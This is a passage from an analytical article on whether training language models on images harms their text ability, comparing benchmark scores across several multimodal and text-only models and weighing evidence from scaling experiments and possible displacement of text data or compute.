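The two multimodal models score about one point higher on average than the three text-only ones, which is roughly a month of progress for the field. The intervals for all five models overlap. If learning about images seriously damaged text ability, the multimodal models should have scored lower, unless their developers were better at everything else.

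A year earlier, a similar comparison favored the text-only model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, trained on images and text together and released in April 2025, scored 133.0, while DeepSeek's text-only V3 update from the month before scored 137.1. The two companies' data, post-training and network designs also differed, so few people would blame images for that gap. Similar differences make it impossible to credit images for Kimi K2.5's small lead.

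Comparing one company's models before and after it added images to training removes some of these differences. Moonshot's text-only Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146.1 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.5, which was also trained on images, scored 148.2 less than three months later. At the field's average pace, the gain would have been about 3 points. The shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and the extra 15 trillion tokens of training included a lot of text, so the comparison can't show how much the images helped or hurt.

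### What this means for the leading models

These experiments don't show harm to text performance large enough to support the claim that text progress stalled because effort went to other media. With a fixed amount of text, adding images changed the text loss by a few hundredths at most, as long as the developers kept enough text in the later stages of training. Whether the loss rose or fell depended on the captions and the network. Any company that tested its model on text before releasing it would easily notice damage as large as that in the worst late-fusion runs.

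The results may not carry over exactly to leading models. GPT-4 probably used roughly 2,000 times as much training compute as Tong and colleagues' largest runs. The experiments also measured text prediction and performance on fairly simple tests before the models had any reasoning training, so a small difference in loss could lead to a larger or smaller difference on hard mathematics.

Displacement is harder to rule out, because the large developers don't disclose whether their image, audio and video tokens were added to the available text or replaced some of it. Replacement is less likely in pretraining because high-quality text is running short, and a company that has already used its best text has little left to displace. But training on images still takes computing power and researchers' time that could have gone to more reinforcement learning on text. Even a complete list of training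 data wouldn't show how much that would have improved text scores. The companies could find out by training a smaller text-only version of their own recipe with the same total compute, and some may have done so without publishing the results.
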